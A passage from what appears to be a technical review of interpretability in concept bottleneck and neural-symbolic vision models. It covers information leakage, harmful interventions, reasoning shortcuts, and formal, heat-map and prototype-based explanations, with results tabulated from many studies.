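Instead of having a system learn symbols from task labels, a designer can get them from a vision-language model trained on huge numbers of images with text. The 2026 review gives a reason to expect good symbols from such models. To match so many images with their captions, a model probably has to distinguish elementary concepts such as colors and shapes.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared the symbols assigned by three models with people's labels on three datasets: computer-generated shapes, photographs of celebrities' faces, and photographs of birds. On birds, 97% of the symbols that Grounding DINO assigned were right, and it found 90% of those that people had labeled. On the shapes, only 18% of its assignments were right, and CLIP did best with 32%. LLaVA-Phi3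 did best on faces, where about two thirds of its assignments were right. The team suspects that the models did poorly on the shapes because the computer-generated pictures looked too unlike the images in their training data, and doubts that the models are ignorant of colors and shapes.

The team then trained concept bottleneck models on these symbols to detect a red pill-shaped object, classify a celebrity's gender, or identify a bird as one of 200 species. The symbol score is the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a system ranks images that have a property above images that lack it. Each cell lists the label F1 first and the symbol AUC second, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

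| Source of the symbols | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's marks | 99 / 99 | 95 / 75 | 69 / 91 |
| CLIP, in a system called LF-CBM | 96 / 31 | 99 / 41 | 68 / 25 |
| CLIP, in a system called LaBo | 76 / 31 | 97 / 38 | 27 / 25 |
| Grounding DINO | 52 / 24 | 98 / 32 | 60 / 79 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 54 / 17 | 95 / 51 | 66 / 43 |

On faces, every system with machine-made symbols predicted labels at least as accurately as the system that had learned its symbols from people, even though its symbols were worse. LF-CBM also came close to that system's label accuracy on shapes and birds. A learned last step can get right answers from poor symbols partly through leakage, in which a symbol's numerical value carries information not described by its name.

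The symbol scores are safer for comparing systems than for measuring accuracy. Random guessing normally scores 50 on this measure, so a score of 25 would mean that a system tends to rank images backwards, which is hard to believe of so many systems at once. The results also carry over only partly to neural-symbolic systems, because a bottleneck model's last step can adapt to wrong symbols during training, whereas a hand-written rule stays fixed. With symbols this poor, a fixed rule would probably give more wrong answers, and its users would at least notice a problem.

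These scores also don't describe the models of late 2026. Debole and colleagues used small models that were already behind the state of the art in April 2025, because larger ones cost much more to run on a whole training set. They expected that larger models might produce better symbols. The 2026 review, last updated in August, still advises caution, but the studies it cites in support date from 2025 or earlier. Besides Debole's results, it cites Wüst and colleagues (2025) as evidence that pretrained models can fail to identify some basic visual concepts.

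The review also describes a related failure in systems without fixed rules. Stein and colleagues (2025) studied language models that receive a task and produce both the symbols and a program that computes the answer from them. The models sometimes invented symbols with little basis in the input and still reached high accuracy. This resembles a reasoning shortcut because the answers do not reveal the error, but the cause must be different, since there is no fixed rule whose ambiguity could explain it. The model can adjust the program and the symbols to each other, so a reader of the program has even less reason to assume that a symbol's name fits the image.

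### When the reasoning is learned too

If people write the rules, correct symbols are enough for correct decisions. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, asked whether the same is true of systems that must learn to reason. They generated images of number puzzles such as Sudoku and compared two versions of a logic tensor network. One went from the image to the solution in a single step. The other refined its solution over many steps, and its training rewarded progress at each of them. Both read the digits they had trained on with about 95% accuracy.

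They then gave both versions puzzles that differed from the training puzzles in one of three ways.

| New puzzles | Solved in one step | Solved in many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 8% | 62% |
| New arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Longer chains of deduction | 4% | 36% |

The paper gives overall accuracies of 11.3% and 51.2%, although the three results for the second version average 50%. Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary for this kind of reasoning but not sufficient.

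The comparison is less direct evidence for "not sufficient" than it seems. Shahid and Rothe call the one-step version "grounding-only", but they trained it on the whole solution of each puzzle, so it too had to learn some reasoning. The two versions also differ in design, and the extra steps alone might explain much of the gap. A third version provides better evidence. It received the correct symbols instead of an image and learned only the step-by-step reasoning, yet it performed worse than the version that had to read the images itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.45 for satisfying the puzzles' constraints, compared with 0.76 for the image-reading version, and it solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 on average. Shahid and Rothe suggest that practice with uncertain symbols makes the learned reasoning more robust.

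The test with unfamiliar digits is evidence against the claim that grounding is necessary, at least if grounding means giving symbols their right names. Neither version had seen the digits 5 to 9 in training, and both read them with close to zero accuracy. The step-by-step version still solved 31 of 50 puzzles. Its rules operated on the network's internal representations rather than on the digits' names. In those representations, a 7 and an 8 were far enough apart to count as different digits, and Sudoku requires little more than telling digits apart. An explanation that named the digits in one of these solutions would have misnamed nearly every unfamiliar one.

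## Symbols that carry more than their names say

A network can assign every symbol correctly and still pass on information that the symbols' names don't cover. People who test symbols usually round each value, so anything above 0.5 counts as "yes", but the rest of the system calculates with the exact number. Many different numbers round to "yes", so the exact number can contain extra information. This is the leakage that can help bottleneck models get right answers from poor symbols.

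### Two values that both mean "yes"

Suppose a driving system has one symbol, "pedestrian", and a learned last step instead of a handwritten rule. The car should stop for people on the road and drive past people on the sidewalk, but no symbol records where a person is standing. In training, the network can learn to give "pedestrian" a value of 0.97 for a person on the road and 0.91 for a person on the sidewalk. The last step learns to calculate the score 50 × (value − 0.94) and turns it into a probability of "stop" with the standard formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

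| Scene | Value of "pedestrian" | Rounded | Score | Probability of "stop" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the road | 0.97 | yes | 1.5 | 0.82 | stop |
| Person on the sidewalk | 0.91 | yes | −1.5 | 0.18 | go |
| Nobody | 0.05 | no | −44.5 | almost 0 | go |

The symbol is correct in all three scenes, so comparing it with people's labels would reveal no fault. The explanation "there is a pedestrian" is true of the first two scenes, but it can't explain why the car stops in one and drives on in the other. Unlike a reasoning shortcut, which makes the explanation false, leakage can leave it true but missing the information that determined the decision.

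Handwritten rules leave less room for leakage, but they don't prevent it if the rule layer calculates with probabilities. The stop rule used so far has no symbol for cyclists. Suppose the network responds to a cyclist by giving 0.4 to "red light" and 0.4 to "pedestrian". Both values round to "no", which is correct, and applying the rule to the rounded values gives "go". But the rule layer uses the unrounded values and gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops.

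### Concept bottleneck models

Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed from an older idea. They resized one layer of an ordinary image network to have one neuron for each human-named concept, then used human labels to train each neuron to predict its concept.

The team tried this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as wing color. They trained the models in three ways:

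- In independent training, the last step learns from the true concept values that people marked.
- In sequential training, the network learns the concepts first, and the last step then learns from the network's predictions.
- In joint training, both parts learn at the same time, and the penalty combines errors in the concepts with errors in the final output.

On the X-rays, the jointly trained model had an average error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. It misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for the independently trained model. The jointly trained model therefore seemed to lose little accuracy by using readable symbols. But joint training rewards leakage, because the network can reduce errors in the final output by adjusting the exact values of its symbols.

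### The first evidence

A year later, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested the X-ray models with only one finding at a time (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021). A single finding is weak evidence of the grade of arthritis, so each model should have predicted the grade poorly. For comparison, the researchers trained a predictor on the true values of the findings.

| Model | Error with one finding | Error with all ten |
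|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values of the findings | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models performed almost as well after the team removed nine of the ten findings. Each did much better than a predictor given the true value of the one remaining finding, so the model's number for that finding must have carried other information about the X-ray. The independently trained models performed about as well as that predictor. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to make the models work as intended.

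Symbols can also carry extra information under sequential training, in which the network learns its symbols before anyone introduces the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their system had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the symbols "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both symbols was now always "no", so a predictor using those true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The trained last step reached 69%. According to the team, a symbol's value depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance also reflects other features of the image.

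In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the model had symbols for only two of them. The team trained both parts of the model jointly, and its accuracy exceeded 90%. However, the values of each symbol also contained considerable information about the third number. Adding an unnamed value to hold the missing information did not help, because it didn't reliably capture that information and the named symbols still contained some of it. In a further test, the team used a method that removes correlations between symbols, but could still predict each concept from values assigned to others.

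### Measuring the surplus

A simple measure follows from these experiments. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the accuracy a model has beyond the best possible predictor that receives the true symbols:

leakage = accuracy of the model − best accuracy with the true symbols, or zero if the difference is negative.

In the odd-or-even task, the leakage is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. In the task with three numbers, the two known signs settle the label when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the label depends on the third number, and a predictor can only guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, and the leakage is more than 15 points. Mahinpei and colleagues mistakenly put this ceiling at about 83%, even though their own predictor scored exactly 75% with true values.

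A positive result is strong evidence of leakage, but a result of zero proves little, because ordinary errors can hide the surplus. With all ten findings, the joint X-ray model had an error of 0.42, far above the 0.16 achievable with the true values, so it shows no surplus, although the same training method leaked heavily with one finding. A developer also needs images with labeled symbols to measure the best accuracy achievable with true symbols, and a poorly trained reference predictor would make leakage look larger than it is. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt models with a side channel, an openly declared path for information that the symbols don't cover, because such models can exceed the best accuracy with true symbols by design.

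The measure also misses leaked information that doesn't improve the output. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) instead measures how much the symbols' values reduce uncertainty about properties for which the model has no symbol. On MPI3D, a collection of images of simple objects, a standard bottleneck model removed 28% of the uncertainty about one such property, compared with 35% for an ordinary network. It even removed 7% of the uncertainty about a property that was irrelevant to the task. But this method only finds leaks about the properties chosen for testing, and it requires labels for them.

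### Corrections that make decisions worse

A person who intervenes replaces a symbol's value and expects to change only what the symbol stands for. If the value leaks, replacing it also erases or alters the other information it carried. In the example with one symbol, suppose a passenger sees someone on the sidewalk and sets the symbol from 0.91 to 1 to confirm that the system is right. The score becomes 50 × 0.06 = 3, and the probability of "stop" jumps from 0.18 to 0.95, so the car stops for someone who isn't in its way.

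The reverse code would be more dangerous. The network could use values between 0.85 and 0.94 for people on the road and higher values for people on the sidewalk, and a more flexible last step could learn to stop in the first case and drive on in the second. Both codes fit the training data equally well. But under the reverse code, if a passenger confirmed a pedestrian on the road by setting the symbol to 1, the car would drive on.

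Koh and colleagues found a mild case of this in 2020. Replacing predicted findings with true values helped most of their X-ray models, and correcting two findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections slightly increased the error in a joint model whose training gave little weight to the findings. The bird models had a further problem, because their last step used raw scores that have no fixed value for "yes". The team therefore set each corrected attribute to a score near the top or bottom of those seen in training. When they passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, corrections worked better, but the share of misidentified birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

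Almudévar and colleagues also found that error in standard bottleneck models can rise when people correct several symbols. They attribute this to leakage, but leakage is probably not the only cause. As Koh and colleagues point out, the last step in joint and sequential models learns from predicted values, so the true values people supply differ from its training input. That mismatch could raise error even if the predictions had carried no extra information.

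### A fault in the design, or a useful feature?

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't require the value to exclude anything else. A single value could even encode the whole image and still meet the requirement. To reduce leakage, they add a penalty whenever a value departs from a fixed target, such as 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". With the strongest penalty, measured leakage on MPI3D fell from 28% to zero, while the accuracy of the symbols on other datasets hardly changed.

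Label accuracy on MPI3D fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the fall shows how much the original model had relied on unnamed information, and is not a defect of the remedy. The named symbols in this dataset carry very little information about the label, so almost all of the original accuracy came from leakage. A user who read the symbols as the reasons for the model's decisions would have been misled nearly every time.

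In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from losses like this one. Lists of symbols are almost always incomplete in practice, because people can't foresee or afford to mark everything that matters. A model that may use only the listed symbols will often be too inaccurate for anyone to want. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore considers leakage benign if the model retains the information about the label that the symbols lack and keeps the information about each named concept in the part of the model that a correction changes.

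Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs, using 22 of the 112 attributes. A bottleneck model with independent training, which leaks little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model, which had 500 unnamed values in addition to its 22 symbols, identified 73.3%, and its symbols were about as good as the first model's. Its training penalized errors that remained after every symbol was set to its true value. Corrections improved the answers of the model trained with this penalty, while some leaky models trained without it hardly responded to corrections.

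The study also compared which inputs had the largest weights in the last step. For an average species, the leaky and strict models shared 4.3 of their top five inputs, while two strict models with different random starting points shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual measures. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point gap in accuracy shows that the unnamed values often determine the answer.

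Espinosa Zarlenga replies that explanations from a strict model are partial too if the list of symbols is incomplete. This is true of explanations of the bird's species, which 22 attributes can't always determine, but not of explanations of the model's decision. When a strict model names the wrong species, its symbols fully account for the mistake, whereas a leaky model's symbols may not account even for its correct answers. The defense therefore supports leaky models as tools that people can correct, but their explanations don't fully report the computation. Accepting it also means giving up the first premise of the opacity argument, that the last step receives only the symbols.

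*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote, proved that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. A correction can increase the error by any amount even when the first condition holds as nearly as anyone likes and the second holds exactly. For example, suppose the symbol "pedestrian" is often wrong at dusk, but the decisions are right because an unnamed value signals when the last step should reverse the symbol. If a person corrects the symbol while the unnamed value stays the same, the last step reverses the correct symbol and the decision becomes wrong.

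Verghese and colleagues then tested partial corrections, because few people would check dozens of symbols for each image. They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, trained models with unnamed values on each list, and applied the corrections in 512 random orders. With the penalty from the earlier study, the models did better after all 50 corrections than before any, but in 91.2% of the orders the average error rose above its starting level at some point. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, reduced this share to 51.4% and left accuracy almost unchanged at about 78%. The remaining harm was small, as the largest rise in average error fell by 93%. These are averages over many images, so a person can't use them to tell whether the next correction to a particular image will help.

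Harm was more common when the list of attributes left out more of what mattered. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) address the cause more directly with a model that learns which unnamed values tend to vary with which symbols. When someone corrects a symbol, the model also updates those values. They report that the model regains accuracy lost to incomplete lists and still responds well to corrections. In the dusk example, this update could switch off the signal to reverse the symbol, if the model had learned that the two are connected.

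### Would strict yes-or-no symbols stop the leak?

A designer could round each symbol to "yes" or "no" before the last step uses it. The symbol could then leak extra information only by being wrong, because a correct value depends only on whether the thing it names is present. For example, to distinguish the road from the sidewalk, the network would have to output "no" for people on the sidewalk. A test with labeled images would reveal this error, whereas leakage through unrounded values can stay hidden.

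Mahinpei and colleagues warn that yes-or-no symbols can still carry more information than people expect. They arbitrarily divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 into two groups, used group membership as a meaningless symbol, and repeated this to create more symbols. They then predicted whether each digit was odd or even.

| Number of meaningless symbols | Accuracy with yes or no | Accuracy with exact values |
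|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The surplus measure would not count the middle column as leakage, because the true values of these symbols alone yield that accuracy. But the result also shows that a learned last step can use accidental correlations between symbols and labels, so good predictions from yes-or-no symbols are not evidence that the symbols are sensible reasons for them. Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict this by letting designers specify which symbols may affect which outputs, so that "T-shirt", for example, depends on "tops" and not on every symbol in the model.

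How much accuracy a model loses by rounding its symbols depends on how well the symbols cover the task. Almudévar and colleagues tested two types of model that round their symbols, autoregressive and stochastic bottleneck models. The table gives the accuracy of the labels.

| Model | MPI3D | Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
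| Autoregressive, rounded | 24.2% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Stochastic, rounded | 24.2% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 91.8% |

For the animals, 20 of the 85 available attributes were nearly enough to determine the species, and rounding lowered the score by at most about one point. On MPI3D, the drop was 76 points. A developer can treat a large drop as a sign that the list lacks an important symbol. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend this check, with experts helping to define the missing concepts.

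Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.45, a cautious driver would want the car to stop or slow down, but rounding that value to "no" lets it drive on. A designer could lower the threshold for "yes", but the symbol would then mean "possibly a pedestrian", and its name should reflect that.

### When the system learns its rules too

Bottleneck models learn their last step, and some neural-symbolic systems also learn their rules from data. The symbols and rules can then both be wrong in ways that cancel out, even if every symbol is strictly yes or no. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls this a joint reasoning shortcut.

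In one example, a system has to output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The training data contain no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The system learns to replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtract the second result from the first.

| First digit | Second digit | Correct output | Output of the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
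| odd | odd | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| odd | even | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| even | odd (not in training) | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

If people had supplied the correct rule, the same wrong symbols would still have given the right answer for the last pair, because 0 + 1 is odd. In this example, the wrong symbols would make only the explanation wrong under a fixed rule, but they can also cause wrong decisions when the rule is learned.

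Learned rules also allow far more wrong solutions. For a version of the task with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts under a fixed rule and about 100,000 when the system learns the rule as well. One reason is that a learned rule can give any output for combinations of symbols that the network never produces. The count leaves out harmless renamings that the learned rule undoes.

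The team then trained several systems on the full task, with all kinds of pairs. They scored each learned rule by giving it the true digits and checking its answers. The scores are F1 scores, and guessing would get about 50.

| System | Rule | Label | Symbols | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | supplied | 99 | 43 | none |
| Bottleneck model without marked symbols | learned | 90 | 9 | 54 |
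| Deep Symbolic Learning | learned | 94 | 7 | 52 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | learned | 99 | 7 | 50 |

The three systems that learned their rules got most answers right, but their symbols were nearly always wrong and their rules did no better than chance on true digits. A person who read such a rule would learn nothing about odd and even sums. The problem comes from the task rather than from learning rules. When the same bottleneck model had to output the sum itself, a task that allows no joint shortcuts, it scored 98 or more for the labels, the symbols and the rule.

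In their review, Marconato and colleagues conclude that marking symbols and training on several tasks at once help against joint shortcuts but don't rule out all of them. Bortolotti and colleagues tested the effect of marks on a bottleneck model trained without even-odd pairs. With no help, the model scored 99 on the kinds of pairs it had trained on and 1 on even-odd pairs. Showing it the correct output for true digits left the even-odd score at 1, marking every digit raised it to 40, and doing both raised it to 97. Even with both, the learned rule scored only 69 when the team gave it the true digits of even-odd pairs, and this result varied widely from run to run.

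## Whether the perception module can itself be explained

An explanation can go further than a trace through the rules, which stops at the symbols. It might cite pixels, image regions, stored examples or parts of the network to explain why the network assigned "red light". If such explanations were good enough, the perception module would no longer be opaque, and the argument's third step would fail.

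### Explaining only the symbols that mattered

The formal method that Paul and colleagues proposed in 2024 works backwards from the decision. It relies on abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that is sufficient for the result. Write κ for the classifier, v for the actual input and X for a set of its features, such as pixels. X is sufficient if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

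X is minimal if removing any feature from it would break this guarantee.

Suppose a tiny network reads three pixels, a, b and c, with values between 0 and 1, and outputs "red light" if 3a + 2b + c is at least 4. In a given image all three are 1, so the score is 6. If a and b keep their values, the score is at least 5 whatever c is, so {a, b} is sufficient for the output. Neither pixel is enough alone, so the set is also minimal. But {a, c} is another minimal explanation, because it guarantees a score of at least 4. A program that tries to discard pixels one by one will find {a, b} if it starts with c, and {a, c} if it starts with b.

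The method first finds a smallest set of symbols that guarantees the decision, then looks for pixels sufficient for those symbols only. In the dashcam example, with "red light" at 0.9, the probability of "stop" is at least 0.9 whatever the value of "pedestrian". "Red light" alone is therefore sufficient, and only that output needs an explanation in terms of pixels.

A decision to go is harder to explain because it depends on both symbols. To guarantee "no pedestrian", the explanation has to fix enough pixels that no change to the others could make the network detect a pedestrian. Those pixels might cover most of the road.

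Paul and colleagues also assume that the network reads a separate input for each symbol, such as one digit at a time, but the dashcam network reads both symbols from the same image. Pixels that guarantee "red light" would still guarantee "stop", but the set might not be minimal for that decision, because a smaller set might guarantee that at least one of the two symbols applies without determining which.

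### How large the explanations are

The team tested the method on three kinds of puzzle: comparing handwritten binary numbers, matching strings of handwritten digits to a pattern, and finding the shortest path on the grid with ghosts. Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, checked whether sets of pixels were sufficient. The team compared the method with SHAP, a popular alternative that estimates how much each pixel contributed but offers no guarantees. These are the average results for the grid puzzle, whose images have 10,000 pixels.

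| Method | Pixels in the explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first, then Marabou | 1,617 | 8 min 13 s |
| The same, guaranteed only for similar images | 1,033 | 10 min 4 s |
| Rules first, then SHAP | 1,728 | 1 s |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid system | 456 | 20 h 45 min |
| SHAP on a plain network | 7,038 | 5 min 14 s |

The fourth method gave the smallest explanations, but it scattered the pixels over all 25 cells, and Paul and colleagues say the result makes no sense.

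Most of the reduction in the first row comes from the rules. On average, the path depended on 4.4 of the 25 cells. Those 4.4 cells contain about 1,776 pixels, and Marabou could discard only 9% of them. On strings of ten digits, the rules used about three of the ten images, and Marabou could discard 41% of their pixels. The method is therefore good at showing which symbols mattered, but it reveals much less about why the network assigned them.

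The order in which the program tries to discard pixels also makes the explanations look more natural. Paul and colleagues have it start with dark pixels and pixels near the edges, because digits and game figures are bright and central. If it started at the top left instead, most of the explanation would be at the bottom of the image, with the same guarantee. A neat set of pixels on the digit is therefore weak evidence that the network recognizes digits the way people do.

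Running time limits the method to small networks. The digit network had two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the plain networks were too large for Marabou. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), the proof problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. That paper's algorithm starts with a simplified network, chosen so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and adds detail until the explanation is minimal. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) discards irrelevant pixels without having to choose an order, and reports smaller explanations in less time on medium to large networks. Faster proofs reduce the time needed to find the relevant pixels but don't make those pixels easier to interpret.

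### Heat maps that miss the named part

A heat map colors the regions of an image that contributed most to a symbol's value. It is easier to read than a list of pixels, and it could expose the error in the dashcam system if the map for "red light" highlighted a pedestrian.

On bird photographs, the heat map for a symbol often fails to single out the part that the symbol names. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for a wing symbol covered the whole bird and the map for leg color missed the leg. They suspected that the heat-map methods might be at fault. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) concluded instead, from similar maps, that the models did not need to see a part to make a prediction about it.

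Heat maps alone cannot decide between these views, but hiding parts of the image can. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out parts of each bird and measured how much the symbols' values changed on a scale from 0 to 1. In a standard bottleneck model, hiding the relevant part changed a value by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's color when the tail was hidden, so a heat map that did not highlight the tail would have described the model correctly.

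The training labels help explain this behavior. In the usual version of the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same labels, even when a labeled part is out of view. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels agree with people's annotations of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network can therefore score well by recognizing the species and filling in its typical features.

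The team then built a model that computes each symbol from a single small patch, so anyone can see which patch produced it without a heat-map method. When trained on species labels, the model used a patch near the right place for 80% of head symbols but only 18% of body symbols. It mostly predicted wings, bodies and tails from the head, which is a good clue to the species. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the figure for bodies to 46%, but tails reached only 8% and legs 4%.

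The problem extends beyond birds. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show a model that correctly detects a lamp's shade while its heat map peaks on the stem. They tested twelve earlier models on six image collections and counted a hit if a square around the map's peak touched the named region. This was a lenient test because the square covered about a sixth of the image. The best earlier model scored between 56% and 65% on four collections and about 90% on the other two.

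Their own model, trained on images in which people had outlined the regions, had a hit rate between 83% and 99.9%. Training it without the outlines lowered the hit rate by 35 to 81 points but hardly changed the accuracy of its symbols. A developer who measured only symbol accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

Even a well-placed map shows only where the evidence was. A map centered on a traffic light does not show whether the network responded to the color, the brightness or the shape of the housing. Yan and colleagues add that a network's features at one location can contain information from elsewhere in the image, so even the location is uncertain. They therefore also tested what happened when they removed the highlighted region.

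### Comparison with stored examples

Prototype networks compare patches of a new image with prototypes, which are patches stored from training images, and add up the weighted similarities. They explain their output by showing the prototypes that matched best. A perception module of this kind might justify "pedestrian" by displaying a few photographs of people.

The best-matching prototype can be a misleading reason for a network's classification. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an invented network for telling penguins apart. Two of the network's five prototypes are typical of emperor penguins, two are typical of royal penguins, and one fits both.

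| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Match, image 1 | Match, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 scores 47 for emperor penguin and 115 for royal penguin, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin, and the explanation is "it has a royal penguin's beak". Image 2 also matches the royal penguin's beak best, but it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin. The same explanation fits both images, even though the network classifies them differently.

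The remedy is to list enough matches to guarantee the decision, which applies the abductive idea again. Networks of this type usually have ten prototypes per class, but Soria and colleagues found that the ten best matches were rarely enough. On bird photographs, guaranteeing the decision took 239 prototypes on average, 217 when the network was right and 352 when it was wrong. Hardly anyone would read an explanation that long, but unusual length could serve as a warning that the decision may be wrong.

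The number of prototypes needed depends heavily on the design of the network. In *Beyond L₂*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) compared five designs on the same birds. The original design needed 314 prototypes on average. PIP-Net, in which most weights are zero and none is negative, needed 18, and its accuracy was about one point lower.

A viewer can look through eighteen photographs but still has to guess what they have in common with the new image. If a prototype for "pedestrian" shows legs on a crosswalk, the network may have matched the legs or the stripes. The names in the penguin table would not help with a real network, because Soria's team added them for the reader and the network has no such labels. Comparing patches also doesn't ensure that a symbol is based on the right part. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the prototype model ProtoCBM hit the named region on only 28% of the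 bird images, half the rate of the best earlier model.

### Tracing circuits inside the network

Circuit tracing is a search for the neurons that compute a symbol and the connections between them. Marra and colleagues suggest using it, along with replacement models, to complement traces through the rules. Replacement models are networks trained to stand in for the original in a form that is easier for people to study.

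In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues examined how an image classifier detects cars. They found a neuron that responded to cars and traced its inputs to neurons that responded to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. This is close to a readable definition of a car. In the next layer, however, the network spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly responded to dogs, which made the signal much harder to follow.

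In the dashcam system, a circuit could show that "red light" had one set of inputs that responded to lamps and another that responded to people. An engineer would then learn that the symbol stood for both, which the other methods show only one image at a time. But the engineer would first have to work out what each set responded to, typically by looking at images that activate it. The label "responds to people" is then a claim about what a part of the network stands for, and it can be wrong in the same way as the name of a symbol.

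### Does defining "car" by "wheel" help?

Each rule added to explain perception makes one more step readable but leaves an opaque step below it. For example, a designer could add a rule that something is a car if it has a wheel and a window. The system could then explain the label "car", but a network would still assign "wheel". If the designer defined "wheel" by "tire" and "hub", a network would assign those labels instead.

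More rules can also mean more errors, because an explanation that cites both a wheel and a window is true only if the network is right about both. If the network recognized whole cars as accurately as it recognizes each part, its explanations would be less detailed but generally more likely to be true.

Defenders of layered explanations can reply that the definitions can stop at symbols that people can easily check. Most people agree on what a wheel is, can point to one in a photograph, and can cover it to see whether the symbol changes. In a few cases, a short program, such as a rule that counts bright red pixels, can replace the network, which ends the regress completely.

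The bird experiments support part of this reply. Wings and tails are simple, visible parts, yet networks labelled them using evidence from the head, so breaking a symbol into parts does not make a network use those parts. But the researchers could detect the error because they could compare the tail's location with that of the network's evidence.

"Suspicious lesion" is harder to break down. Doctors look for signs such as asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven color. These are properties of the whole lesion, so they can't be covered separately. Hiding the lesion would show whether the network relied on it or on something beside it, such as a ruler, but not whether the network used the lesion's asymmetry or its color. Raman and colleagues make the related point that every network passes their test when a symbol depends on the entire image, because there is no irrelevant region to hide.

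The same contrast affects how researchers prepare their tests. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) measures how much a symbol's value falls when the corresponding image region is deleted. For symbols such as "striped blue wing", the researchers could mark the wing once and use that location for every symbol about wings. They made an exception for a collection of skin images.

Some signs of a suspicious lesion are still easier to check than the overall judgement. A program can measure the diameter from an outline of the lesion. A network might have to draw that outline, but a doctor can see at a glance whether it fits. Doctors have no such quick check for "irregular border", and two of them may disagree about it. Layered explanations therefore help most when people can already identify a symbol's parts with confidence, and they help least in the cases where an expert would most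 want an explanation of the network's output.

### Can a person use a list of pixels?

A set of sufficient pixels comes with a proof that the network would give the same answer for any image with exactly the same values at those pixels. Almost no other photograph meets that condition, so a driver cannot use the proof to predict what the network will do at the next traffic light. The reader must also work out what the pixels have in common. Soria and colleagues argued in 2025 that pixels are the wrong level of description for human users.

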